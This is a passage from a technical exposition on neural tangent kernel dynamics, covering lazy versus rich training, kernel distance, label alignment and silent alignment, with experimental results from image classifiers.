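With $s=3$, the kernel entry for the first input only needs to grow from 72 to 72.11, so the kernel barely changes. With $s=0.1$, the entry grows from 0.08 to 4.0, and nearly all of the kernel ends up along the labels. Both measures of alignment differ clearly between these two runs. They barely differ between $s=0.1$ and $s=0.01$, because the trained kernel already points almost entirely along the labels at $s=0.1$, and a smaller $s$ mainly affects how much it grows. The relative change, which includes size, is a hundred times larger at $s=0.01$.

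This example is too small to show differences in alignment or in the final function. With only two inputs, every centred kernel matrix is a multiple of the same matrix, so CKA with the labels equals 1 before training starts and never changes. The two data points also determine both coefficients, so every run ends at the same function, $\beta=(1,0)$, whether the kernel changes by 0.1% or by a factor of thousands.

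### Unequal layers

In Woodworth's model the weights all start at one size, so a single number describes them. In general the layers can start at different sizes, and then the overall scale does not settle the regime. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, worked this out for a linear network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $a$ is a number and $w$ a vector. With equal learning rates for both layers, gradient flow conserves the difference

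$$\delta=a^2-\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The kernel is $K(x,x')=x^\top(a^2I+ww^\top)\,x'$. Scaling $a$ up and $w$ down by the same factor changes $\delta$ and the kernel but not the function the network computes.

Suppose the starting function has $\lVert aw\rVert=0.1$ and the target has length 1 and points in another direction. In a balanced start, $\delta=0$ and both $a$ and $\lVert w\rVert$ are about 0.32. Training from this start is rich. Both grow to 1, making the kernel ten times as large, and the kernel's special direction turns from the initial $w$ to the target.

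Now let $a=10$ and $\lVert w\rVert=0.01$. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $a$, so the earlier layer learns faster, and Kunin and colleagues call this an upstream start. The vector $w$ turns toward the target and grows to a length of 0.1, which is enough because $a$ multiplies it by 10. The kernel stays close to $100\,x\cdot x'$ during training, and the network follows the same path as linear regression. Measured by the kernel, training is lazy, even though the hidden unit's activation has changed completely.

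The opposite, downstream start has $a=0.01$ and $\lVert w\rVert=10$. Training first adjusts $a$ quickly, bringing the network as close to the target as the current direction of $w$ allows. The kernel does not change in this phase, so the run looks lazy. It becomes rich later, when $w$ turns, which takes a time proportional to $|\delta|$.

In linear networks, fast rich learning needs balanced layers. With several units and outputs, the shape of the network also matters. If a linear network narrows from input to output and its hidden layer is no wider than it needs to be, an upstream start makes it lazy and a downstream start leads to the delayed rich phase. If the network widens, the effects of the two starts are swapped. *From Lazy to Rich* gives exact solutions for a family of such networks with many outputs, and likewise finds that the overall scale, the relative scale and the architecture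 together determine the regime.

ReLU networks behave differently because the direction of a unit's incoming weights determines which inputs switch it on, and the NTK depends on which units are on for each input. In an upstream start, the small incoming weights change direction quickly, so many units switch on for different inputs than before. This changes the kernel a lot, even though the parameters move only a short distance. In a downstream start, the large incoming weights hardly change direction, so the same units stay on for each input and training is lazy, unless there are too few units to fit the data that way.

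Kunin and colleagues confirmed this in student networks learning from a small teacher, like those of Chizat and colleagues. At the same small overall scale, the student's units aligned with the teacher's from an upstream start but not from a downstream start. This agrees with an earlier analysis by Luo and colleagues, which found that an infinitely wide two-layer network with a small overall scale is still lazy if its first-layer weights are sufficiently larger than its second-layer weights.

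The balance between layers does not determine the regime by itself either. Kunin and colleagues point out that the NTK and mean-field scalings of a wide two-layer network give individual units the same distribution of $\delta$, with mean zero, yet training is lazy under the NTK scaling and rich under the mean-field scaling.

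## The view that richness is how far the kernel moves

If lazy training means that the gradients hardly change while the loss falls, the most direct test is to check whether the NTK, which is built from those gradients, has changed since initialization. Geiger and colleagues use the terms this way, saying that a network learns features if its NTK changes during training.

The case for this view is that predictions are lazy whenever the kernel stays fixed, both among training inputs and between training and test inputs. The network's outputs then follow those of its linearised model, even if the hidden layers change. Measuring how far the kernel moves also requires no labels or judgement about which features are useful, and it applies to any architecture.

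With the upstream initialization of Kunin and colleagues, the hidden unit changes but the kernel does not. People who hold this view count such runs as lazy, because for them only the path of the outputs matters.

### Measuring the movement

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose $n$ probe inputs, from the training or the test set, and keep the same ones for the whole run.
2. Before training, compute the gradient of the output at each probe input and take all pairwise inner products. This gives the matrix $K_0$.
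3. At a later step $t$, do the same with the current weights to get $K_t$.
4. Report either the relative change $R$ or the kernel distance $S$, where $A$ is the cosine between the two matrices:

$$R=\frac{\lVert K_t-K_0\rVert_F}{\lVert K_0\rVert_F},\qquad S=1-A(K_t,K_0).$$

(Some papers put CKA, the centred version of the cosine, in place of $A$.)

$R$ responds to changes in both size and direction, $S$ only to changes in direction. If $g=\lVert K_t\rVert_F/\lVert K_0\rVert_F$ is the factor by which the kernel has grown, expanding the square gives

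$$R^2=(g-1)^2+2g\,S .$$

If the kernel doubles in norm without changing direction, the relative change $R$ is 1 and the kernel distance $S$ is 0. If it changes direction while its norm stays the same, $R=\sqrt{2S}$, so even a kernel distance of 0.02 corresponds to a relative change of 20%. When the norm has grown a thousandfold, $R$ is about 1,000 regardless of the kernel's direction.

Growth of the whole kernel by a common factor changes only the speed of learning, even if the factor varies during training. By the strict definition such a run isn't lazy, because its gradients have changed, but its predictions are those of a lazy run. This is a reason not to count growth as richness, and so to prefer $S$, when studying what the network learns. $R$ is more useful for studying how movement depends on scale, because $S$ cannot exceed 1 and so levels off.

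### How movement depends on scale

Geiger and colleagues measured $R$ in the Fashion-MNIST experiments from the previous section, across a range of widths $m$ and output scales $\alpha$. They used test images as probes and averaged over ten random initializations. The hidden units used a smoothed ReLU, and training stopped once the network classified every training image correctly by a set margin.

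As with the test error, the curves for different widths coincided when plotted against $\sqrt m\,\alpha$. They followed two power laws:

$$R\sim(\sqrt m\,\alpha)^{-1}\ \text{ when lazy},\qquad R\sim(\sqrt m\,\alpha)^{-a}\ \text{ with } a\approx1.3 \text{ when rich}.$$

Reducing $\sqrt m\,\alpha$ tenfold thus makes the kernel's relative change about 10 times as large in the lazy regime and about 20 times as large in the rich one. The crossover between the regimes occurs where the kernel changes by roughly its initial size. The shared scaling with the test error is good evidence for this measure of richness, because the test error is computed without the kernel.

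They also gave a heuristic argument for the exponents. If time is measured in units in which a lazy run takes time of order 1, the inputs to the hidden units' nonlinearities change at a rate of order $1/(\sqrt m\,\alpha)$. These inputs therefore change by at most about that amount during a lazy run, which accounts for the first power law.

If $\sqrt m\,\alpha$ is much smaller than 1, these inputs change by order 1 within a time $t_1\sim\sqrt m\,\alpha$. By then the hidden units' contributions to the output add up instead of cancelling, and $f$ has grown by a factor of $\sqrt m$. The scaled output is now of order $\sqrt m\,\alpha$, which is still far too small to fit the labels, so the weights have to keep growing. Suppose that in a network with $L$ hidden layers, all $L+1$ sets of weights grow by a common factor $\lambda$. The output then grows as $\lambda^{L+1}$, and the network fits the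 data when $\lambda^{L+1}\sqrt m\,\alpha\sim1$. The gradient for one set of weights contains the product of the other $L$, and the kernel contains products of two gradients, so the kernel grows as

$$\lambda^{2L}\sim(\sqrt m\,\alpha)^{-2L/(L+1)},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a=\frac{2}{1+1/L}.$$

| Hidden layers $L$ | Predicted exponent $a$ | Measured exponent $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
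| 3 (main experiments) | 1.50 | about 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.7 |

The agreement is decent for two and five hidden layers and weaker for three. Geiger and colleagues consider the formula a good approximation, though not necessarily an exact one.

In this argument, the weights grow after $t_1$ but the kernel doesn't have to change direction, so deep in the rich regime a huge $R$ mostly reflects how much the weights had to grow to make up for a small $\alpha$. Showing that the kernel also changed shape requires other evidence, and Geiger and colleagues provide some. They compared the kernel of a wide residual network before and after training on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and found that its growth for a pair of images depended on their classes. They also froze the kernel of a trained network with $\alpha=1$ and ran kernel training with it. The result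 had essentially the same test error as the network, so the final kernel contained what the network had gained by training.

With true ReLUs, Geiger and colleagues found a third regime at intermediate $\alpha$, where $R$ falls only as $\alpha^{-1/2}$. They argue that a ReLU network is smooth in its weights only within small patches, and that crossing a border between patches switches some unit on or off for some input. The number of borders that the weights cross is proportional to $1/\alpha$. If each crossing changes the kernel in an unrelated direction, the total change grows as the square root of that number. The usual $1/\alpha$ law returns only at larger $\alpha$, where the weights stay within one patch.

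### When the kernel moves

Comparing the kernel only at the start and end of training does not show when it changed. In the rich runs of Geiger and colleagues, the loss and the kernel changed sharply around $t_1$, so a measurement well before then would have suggested lazy training.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel while training standard image classifiers, mainly ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed the kernel distance between many pairs of training times, not just between the start and later times. They also defined kernel velocity as the kernel distance between two points 0.4 epochs (passes through the training data) apart, divided by that gap. Velocities are comparable only for the same gap, because for small, smooth changes the kernel distance grows with the square of the change,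 so halving the gap would roughly halve the velocity.

The kernel changed very fast in the first few epochs, then settled to a low, roughly constant, nonzero velocity. Standard training lowers the learning rate in later epochs, which could by itself slow the kernel, so Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. They saw the same pattern.

They also copied a network at different points in training, trained the two copies on differently ordered data, and measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A barrier of high error separated copies made at the very beginning, but it had almost vanished for copies made after two to five epochs. The kernel velocity fell along with the barrier over those first epochs.

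To find out what the early movement was worth, they trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linearisation at that point, and trained only the linear model from there on. Linearising at epoch 0 gives the classic lazy model. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less. After 30 to 90 epochs, the linear model matched a network that had trained normally for all 200. (The linear model had a small advantage in this comparison, since Fort and colleagues stopped its training at the point of lowest test error.)

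Some of the remaining gap came from the learning rate. When the original network was trained further at a very low learning rate instead of being linearised, it outperformed the linear model only if the switch came in the first few epochs. So a network can be rich when measured from its starting weights and close to lazy when measured from epoch 5, provided the learning rate is small from then on. Kernel movement depends on the reference point, and the random start is the most common choice.

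Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, found that after the early phase of training, the kernel keeps changing but stays within a narrow range of directions, which they call the cone effect. Their longer study, *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), shows this for two convolutional networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. They measured the distance from the kernel at a reference time to every later kernel. The distances stayed small when the reference time was late, but were large and showed no such confinement when it was early. The kernel can move at a steady speed and still stay within a bounded distance if it keeps changing direction.

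In the same study, Zhou and colleagues tested how sensitive training is to tiny disturbances by training two identical copies of a network on the same sequence of data and changing the weights of one by about $10^{-7}$. For VGG-16, a change before roughly step 2,500 led to final networks that disagreed on many test images and had a high loss barrier between them. Later changes had far less effect. For ResNet-20, this sensitivity dropped between steps 100 and 500, which is also when its kernel stabilized.

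Zhou and colleagues report that training in the confined phase, where kernel movement is restricted, performs significantly better than fully linearised training. A small kernel distance from a late reference point can therefore still matter for performance, so it would be a mistake to treat this phase as lazy.

### Parameter distance and activation patterns

Two cheaper measurements often accompany the kernel. One is the relative distance that the parameters have moved, $\lVert w-w_0\rVert/\lVert w_0\rVert$. Large $\alpha$ makes it small, but so does width. Geiger and colleagues found

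$$\frac{\lVert w-w_0\rVert}{\lVert w_0\rVert}\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\times\begin{cases}(\sqrt m\,\alpha)^{-1}&\text{when lazy}\\(\sqrt m\,\alpha)^{-b}&\text{when rich.}\end{cases}$$

The growth argument above predicts $b=1/(L+1)$, which is 0.33 for two hidden layers and 0.17 for five. The measured values were 0.35 and 0.23. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front makes parameter distances hard to compare between networks of different widths. If two networks have the same $\sqrt m\,\alpha$, but one is 100 units wide and the other 10,000, their kernels change by the same relative amount while the parameters of the wider one move only a tenth as far. A tiny parameter distance in a wide network is therefore weak evidence of laziness unless one corrects for width.

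The other measurement is the share of ReLU units that keep their state. Chizat and colleagues define a layer's "stability of activations" as the fraction of pairs of a unit and a test image for which the unit is in the same state, on or off, before and after training. They averaged this over the layers of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and treated values near 100% as a strong indicator of linearisation. With $\alpha=10^7$, the average was 100%. Fort and colleagues used the complement, the fraction of on/off states that differ between two times, and found that it changed quickly early in training and slowly later, like the kernel distance.

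The gradient of a ReLU network depends directly on which units are on, so if many units switch, the kernel has usually changed. A lack of switching is weaker evidence that the kernel has stayed the same. Changing only the output weights switches no hidden units, but it changes how much each unit contributes to the lower layers' part of the NTK, which can change the kernel's direction. A stability of 100% therefore rules out only one way of leaving the lazy regime.

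### What it costs to compute

Researchers use such substitutes partly because the NTK is so large. So far the output has been a single number, but a classifier has one output for each class. With $C$ outputs, every pair of inputs has a $C\times C$ block of inner products, so $n$ inputs give an $nC\times nC$ matrix. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) reports that this matrix takes over 1.8 terabytes in double precision for all of CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The matrix is far larger for language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 outputs at each position, so a single text of 2,000 tokens gives a matrix with $10^8$ rows.

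The gradients also take up memory. With $P$ parameters, the usual method computes $nC$ gradients of length $P$. For a network with 1,000 classes and ten million parameters, the gradients for one image come to $10^{10}$ numbers, or 40 gigabytes in single precision. Computing all the inner products between gradients then requires about $n^2C^2P$ operations.

The easiest saving is to use fewer probe inputs. A thousand CIFAR-10 images need only 0.8 gigabytes for the full matrix. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, reduced the computation without approximating anything. Their starting point is that one can multiply the NTK by a vector without ever forming the matrix, since

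$$K v=J\,(J^{\top}v),$$

where the rows of $J$ are the gradients. The bracket takes one backward pass through the network, and multiplying by $J$ takes one forward pass that carries derivatives along. Building each block from such products costs about $n^2C$ passes in total and avoids the expensive inner products. This always pays for fully connected networks but not for all convolutional ones. A second algorithm uses the repetitive structure of each layer's derivatives. With these methods they computed full $1000\times1000$ blocks for large image classifiers on which earlier work had settled for a kernel with one output.

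That shortcut, called a pseudo-NTK, replaces the $C$ outputs with a single one or with their sum. Mohamadi and colleagues studied the sum divided by $\sqrt C$, which gives an ordinary $n\times n$ matrix and uses $C^2$ times less memory. They proved that for a fully connected ReLU-type network at the start of training, the relative error of this approximation shrinks as one over the square root of the width. This is because each block of the full NTK is then close to a multiple of the identity, so one number per pair of inputs is enough.

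Measuring movement requires comparing $K_0$ with $K_t$, but the theorem applies only to $K_0$. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, the pseudo-NTK did not reliably match the full NTK after training began, although the predictions from kernel regression with the two kernels grew closer as training went on. The pseudo-NTK is also computed from the sum of the outputs, which is an odd quantity to follow in a classifier because adding the same number to every output changes the sum but not the predicted probabilities. A pseudo-NTK could thus miss movement that affects the predictions, or register movement that doesn't.

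Random sampling offers a way to keep all the outputs. The kernel distance needs only three numbers, the traces of $K_tK_0$, $K_t^2$ and $K_0^2$ (a trace is the sum of the diagonal entries). For a vector $z$ of random signs,

$$\operatorname{tr}(K_tK_0)=\mathbb E\big[(K_tz)\cdot(K_0z)\big],$$

so one can estimate each trace by averaging over a number of random vectors, using the products described above. The standard estimator needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ products for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, reduced this to $1/\varepsilon$ for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, such as a kernel or its square. For an error of 1%, that is the difference between something like 10,000 products and 100, up to constant factors. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Empirical NTK*, built a software library, gentk,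 on matrix-free methods of this kind. Their kernel covers all of a network's internal activations as well as its outputs, and they checked their formulas for it on Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters.

The kernel's growth is much easier to track than its change in direction. The trace of the NTK is the sum of the squared gradient lengths, one term for each input and output, so it involves no pairs of inputs. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) tracks the trace during the training of language models, along with a measure of which eigenvalues currently drive the fall in the loss. The full analysis less than doubles the compute needed for training. Both quantities describe the kernel at one moment, so neither can replace the comparison between $K_t$ and $K_0$ that the kernel distance requires.

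## The view that richness is the kernel turning towards the task

The kernel distance measures how far the kernel has turned but not in which direction, and some of the turning may be noise. For example, ReLU units switching on and off can push the kernel in directions unrelated to the task. The kernel could therefore move a long way without becoming any better suited to the task.

The kernel distance can also be tiny when the change matters a lot. In the earlier example, an identity kernel's eigenvalue along the labels rises from 1 to 10. With 2,000 training inputs instead of 100, the kernel distance is only 0.02, because the other 1,999 eigenvalues stay the same. But gradient descent now fits the labels ten times as fast, and alignment with the labels rises from 0.02 to 0.22. People who find such cases decisive measure richness by the rise in label alignment, which also separated the rich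 runs from the lazy ones in the two-input example.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, state both views as definitions. Under Definition A, a network learns features if its empirical NTK changes noticeably during training. Under the stricter Definition B, it learns *useful* features if the alignment between its kernel and the task improves on its initial value. A network whose kernel only grows therefore meets Definition A but not Definition B. For their own model they use Definition A, and they call a changing NTK "at least a *necessary* condition" for feature learning. It is also necessary under Definition B, since alignment can't improve unless the kernel changes.

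### Why alignment speeds up training

Growth of the kernel can speed up training by itself, so the effect of the kernel's direction has to be tested separately. In *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, Shan and Bordelon trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 ReLUs to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They compared its training loss with two simulated runs of kernel training, one with the network's initial kernel and the other with that kernel scaled up, from the first step, to the norm that the network's kernel had at the end of training. The network's loss fell faster than the loss in either simulation.

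They also worked out how a kernel would change if one adjusted the features purely to speed up learning. Let the columns of a matrix $\Psi$ be the feature vectors of the training inputs, so that $K=\Psi^\top\Psi$, and let $r=f-y$ be the error. One step with learning rate $\eta$ leaves a loss of $\lVert(I-\eta K)r\rVert^2$. Now suppose that $\Psi$ itself descends the gradient of this quantity, at a speed $\gamma$. In continuous time,

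$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta Kr,\qquad \frac{d\Psi}{dt}=\gamma\eta\,\Psi rr^\top .$$

The kernel then changes at the rate $\gamma\eta\,(Krr^\top+rr^\top K)$, which is exactly the rate at which $\gamma rr^\top$ shrinks. The sum $K+\gamma rr^\top$ therefore stays constant. If the outputs start at zero, $r$ goes from $-y$ to zero, and the final kernel is

$$K_\infty=K_0+\gamma\,yy^\top .$$

The kernel gains a multiple of $yy^\top$, the ideal kernel of Cristianini and colleagues, and nothing else. (The altered kernel in the example with 2,000 inputs has this form, with $\gamma\lVert y\rVert^2=9$.)

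In this toy model, the features descend the gradient of the *next* step's loss, while the weights of a real network descend the gradient of the current one. Shan and Bordelon compared the model with a wide residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images at several output scales $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the network's kernel hardly changed. With smaller $\alpha$, it aligned sooner and reached a higher final alignment. The losses fell at similar speeds at first and separated once the kernels started to align. With $\gamma$ set from the initial and final alignment of one run, the toy model gave loss and alignment curves of roughly the same shape as the network's.

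Real gradient descent also makes the kernel grow, and sometimes the growth matters more than the alignment. Bordelon and colleagues calculated both effects for a two-layer linear network that takes the eigenfunctions of an initial NTK as its inputs. For slow feature learning,

$$K(t)\approx K_0+\gamma\,(yy^\top E+E\,yy^\top)+2\gamma\,(y^\top K_0^{-1}E\,y)\,K_0,\qquad E=I-e^{-K_0t}.$$

The middle term approaches $2\gamma\,yy^\top$. The last term just multiplies the initial kernel by a growing factor. If the target has so much weight on patterns with small eigenvalues that $y^\top K_0^{-1}y$ is infinite, this factor never stops growing. Bordelon and colleagues call such tasks hard and describe them by an exponent $\beta$ below 1. On hard tasks, feature learning makes the loss fall as $t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}$ instead of $t^{-\beta}$, so with $\beta=0.5$ the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67. On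 easier tasks the kernel also aligns, but the exponent stays the same.

The faster power law is a problem for the alignment view because it comes from the growth term, which label alignment does not measure. Bordelon and colleagues point out that satisfying either definition is not enough for better scaling.

### How gradient descent turns the kernel

Gradient descent on the weights doesn't explicitly adjust the kernel, so why would the kernel align? The two-layer linear network $f(x)=a^\top Wx$ gives the clearest answer. Its NTK is $x^\top W^\top Wx'+\lVert a\rVert^2x^\top x'$, as before. Let the targets be $y=s\,\beta\cdot x$, where $\beta$ is now a unit vector and $s$ the strength of the signal, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs. With the squared loss averaged over examples, gradient flow gives

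$$\frac{da}{dt}=W\Sigma\,(s\beta-W^\top a),\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=a\,(s\beta-W^\top a)^\top\Sigma .$$

If all the weights start small, the product $W^\top a$ is smaller still, and one can ignore it at first. What remains is

$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx s\,W\Sigma\beta,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}\approx s\,a\,(\Sigma\beta)^\top .$$

The vector $s\Sigma\beta$ is the average of $y\,x$ over the training set, which is the correlation between inputs and labels. Every row of $W$ gains a multiple of this vector, so the kernel term $x^\top W^\top Wx'$ gains a rank-one part in that vector's direction.

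The equations are easy to solve when the inputs are "whitened", which means that someone has transformed them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. Then $\Sigma=I$. With $h=W\beta$, the equations become $da/dt=sh$ and $dh/dt=sa$. The sum $a+h$ grows as $e^{st}$ and the difference $a-h$ shrinks as $e^{-st}$, so $h$ approaches $a$, and $W$ approaches $a\beta^\top$. The kernel becomes

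$$K(x,x')\approx\lVert a\rVert^2\,x^\top(\beta\beta^\top+I)\,x' .$$

At the start of training, the kernel of a wide network gives about equal weight to all input directions. Later in training, it gives $\beta$ twice as much weight as any other direction.

Atanasov and colleagues extended this to linear networks with $L$ weight matrices, for which $\beta\beta^\top$ gets the coefficient $L-1$. The eigenvalue along the labels is then $L$ times each of the others. With $d$ input dimensions and at least $d$ training examples, label alignment goes from about $1/\sqrt d$ to $L/\sqrt{L^2+d-1}$. For $d=100$ this gives:

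| Weight matrices $L$ | Label alignment, start | Label alignment, end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The NTK of a two-layer network can end with an alignment of 0.20 even though its first layer has turned completely towards the target. The network's feature kernel, $\lVert a\rVert^2x^\top\beta\beta^\top x'$, has an alignment of 1, but the full NTK also has a second term that cannot turn towards the target, which lowers the alignment. A low final alignment is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy training, and final alignments are not comparable between networks of different depth.

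### Silent alignment

The time at which the kernel turns has a surprising consequence, which Atanasov and colleagues call silent alignment. In the two-layer network with whitened inputs, the kernel turns within a time of order $1/s$, however small the initial weights are. The outputs take longer. Once $W=a\beta^\top$, the network computes $\lVert a\rVert^2\,\beta\cdot x$, and the size $u^2=\lVert a\rVert^2$ follows

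$$\frac{d(u^2)}{dt}=2u^2\,(s-u^2).$$

This is an S-shaped curve from the initial value $u_0^2$ up to $s$, and it reaches the halfway point at about $t=\frac{1}{2s}\log(s/u_0^2)$. Training therefore has two phases:

1. The kernel turns towards the labels while the kernel, the outputs and the gradients are all still small. The loss hardly changes.
2. The kernel keeps its new direction and grows, and the loss falls.

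With $s=1$ and $u_0^2=10^{-4}$, the kernel has done most of its turning by $t=2$, but the loss has fallen by only about 1% and would look like a plateau on its own. The outputs get halfway to their targets at $t=4.6$, or at $t=9.2$ if $u_0^2$ is $10^{-8}$. Smaller initial weights therefore make the outputs take longer to fit without delaying the kernel's turning.

In the second phase the kernel is $g(t)K_\infty$, a fixed matrix times a growing number, so the outputs follow

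$$\frac{df}{dt}=-g(t)\,K_\infty\,(f-y).$$

The factor $g(t)$ affects only the speed of learning. Since the outputs were close to zero when this phase began, the network ends at

$$f(x)\approx k_\infty(x)^\top K_\infty^{-1}y,$$

which is kernel regression with the *final* kernel. For a network with $L$ layers and initial weights of size $\sigma$, the error of this formula is of order $\sigma^L$. The network was never lazy, because its kernel turned and then grew by orders of magnitude. Yet it computes a function that a kernel method would also find, if someone supplied the right kernel.

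The linear network is a poor test of that last claim because, as Atanasov and colleagues note, regression with the kernel from any point in its training, including the start, gives the same final function. Nonlinear networks are a better test. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, label alignment settled at around $t=50$, while the loss and the kernel's size began to change only at around $t=300$. On test images, regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs, but regression with the initial kernel did not. A wide residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly, even though it used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

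The separation between the phases is less certain in deeper networks. With $L \geq 3$ layers and initial weights of size $\sigma$, the time to align and the time to fit both grow as $\sigma^{-(L-2)}$, so starting from smaller weights doesn't make alignment earlier relative to fitting. In simulations of linear networks, alignment still came first. A general argument for nonlinear networks also supports early alignment. It reverses the lazy condition of Chizat and colleagues to show that the gradients change faster than the loss, in relative terms, by a factor of order $\sigma^{-L}$. But this only shows that the gradients change early, while silent alignment also requires them to finish turning before the loss falls.

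Targets with several outputs can break that requirement. A linear network learns such a target as a set of separate components, each with its own strength $s$. The weakest component must align before the strongest one starts to fit, which in a two-layer network means

$$\frac{1}{s_{\min}}\ll\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\log\frac{s_{\max}}{u_0^2}.$$

If the strongest component is ten times as strong as the weakest, the logarithm has to be much larger than 10, so $u_0^2$ must be far below $s_{\max}/22{,}000$.

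Unwhitened inputs cause a more basic problem. The first layer initially turns towards $\Sigma\beta$, which overweights the high-variance input directions, but it has to end up at $\beta$ to fit the data. If two input directions have variances 10 and 1 and the target weights them equally, $\Sigma\beta$ is 39 degrees away from $\beta$, and the first layer has to turn through this angle while the outputs are growing. The kernel is still turning as the loss falls, so its early directions also affect the final function.

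Atanasov and colleagues tested this by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees and training a two-layer ReLU network on each version. Regression with the final kernel matched the network better as the images came closer to fully whitened. The match was worse with the original images, but the final kernel still predicted the network's outputs much better than the initial kernel. Natural images have very unequal variances, so silent alignment should hold only roughly in ordinary image training.

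### Measurements in image classifiers

Under this theory, a few eigenvalues should grow much faster than the rest, and their eigenvectors should line up with the labels. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, tracked both in standard classifiers. They computed the full NTK, a $1000\times1000$ matrix, on batches of 100 images, separately for training and test images.

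For VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the kernel's average and largest eigenvalues had grown more than a hundredfold by the time the network fitted the training set perfectly. The growth was very uneven. Baratin and colleagues measured how evenly the eigenvalues were spread using an "effective rank", the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum. This equals $k$ if $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero. The effective rank fell early in training to below 10% of its initial value, and the top 40 eigenvalues came to make up over 70% of the total. The spectra looked almost identical on training and test images.

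This concentration could happen along any direction, so this view needs evidence that the kernel aligns with the labels. CKA with the labels rose during training for VGG19, for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on MNIST. An experiment in which many training labels were random gives stronger evidence that the kernel captures real structure in the data. While test accuracy was rising, CKA was much higher on the test images, whose labels were correct, than on the training images. Later, as the network memorised the random labels and test accuracy dropped, the effective rank on the training images rose again.

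The kernel also aligns with some examples before others. Baratin and colleagues trained six-layer networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 harder images, either digits with random labels or handwritten Japanese characters. CKA rose sooner and higher on the ordinary digits. It rose later in training on the Japanese characters, which, unlike the randomly labelled digits, have a pattern to learn. Deeper networks showed stronger alignment, as the formula for linear networks predicts. Shan and Bordelon found the same in ReLU networks.

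Results for individual layers are harder to interpret. Baratin and colleagues measured the CKA between the labels and each layer's contribution to the NTK. It passed 0.5 in several intermediate layers but stayed low in the very top ones. They had expected it to increase from layer to layer and had no explanation for why it didn't. For the readout layer, at least, the CKA is low because of how the two matrices are structured. The layer's contribution consists of ten identical copies of the feature kernel, one for each output, with zeros for every pair of different outputs, whereas the label matrix they used also has non-zero entries between different outputs. Even if the last hidden layer separates ten equally common classes perfectly, the cosine between these two matrices is at most $1/10$, and centring barely changes that.

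Canatar and Pehlevan, in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this ceiling. They compared the kernel of each layer's activations with a matrix whose entries are 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise, so a layer that separates the classes perfectly can reach an alignment of 1. They trained residual-type networks with 11 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and analysed the 36 models that reached over 95% training accuracy. The models differed in optimiser, batch size, data augmentation and whether they had skip connections. Alignment with the labels rose steadily from the first layer to the last on both training and test images, while similarity to the raw input fell.

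Test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%, which allowed Canatar and Pehlevan to correlate it with CKA:

| CKA measured on | Last hidden layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Training images | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The last layer's alignment (CKA) on the training images is the easiest of the four measures to compute, but the weakest guide to accuracy. It depended mostly on the optimiser. Using momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, had a correlation of 0.94 with this CKA but only 0.45 with accuracy. Using data augmentation had a correlation of only 0.16 with this CKA but 0.81 with accuracy. One model had a training CKA close to 1 in its last two layers but a test accuracy of 75.2%.

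Canatar and Pehlevan also followed the NTK of a network with four hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, after averaging the kernel over the ten outputs. Its alignment with the labels rose throughout training, and most of the increase came from the feature kernel.

Averaging alignment over outputs can hide whether each output's kernel aligns with that output's labels or every kernel aligns with all the labels. Shan and Bordelon distinguished these cases by comparing each output's kernel with the labels of every class. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST, each output's kernel aligned more with the labels of its own class than with those of other classes. A convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern, which they call kernel specialisation.

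The formula for a two-layer ReLU network shows where specialisation can come from. The lower layer's contribution to the kernel of output $c$ is

$$\sum_i a_{ci}^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x',$$

where $a_{ci}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $c$. Each output's kernel thus gives most weight to the units that this output relies on. Without the nonlinearity, $\phi'$ equals 1 everywhere, and the expression reduces to $x\cdot x'$ times a number. The only part that can align is then the feature kernel, which all outputs share.

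### A single aligned eigenvector

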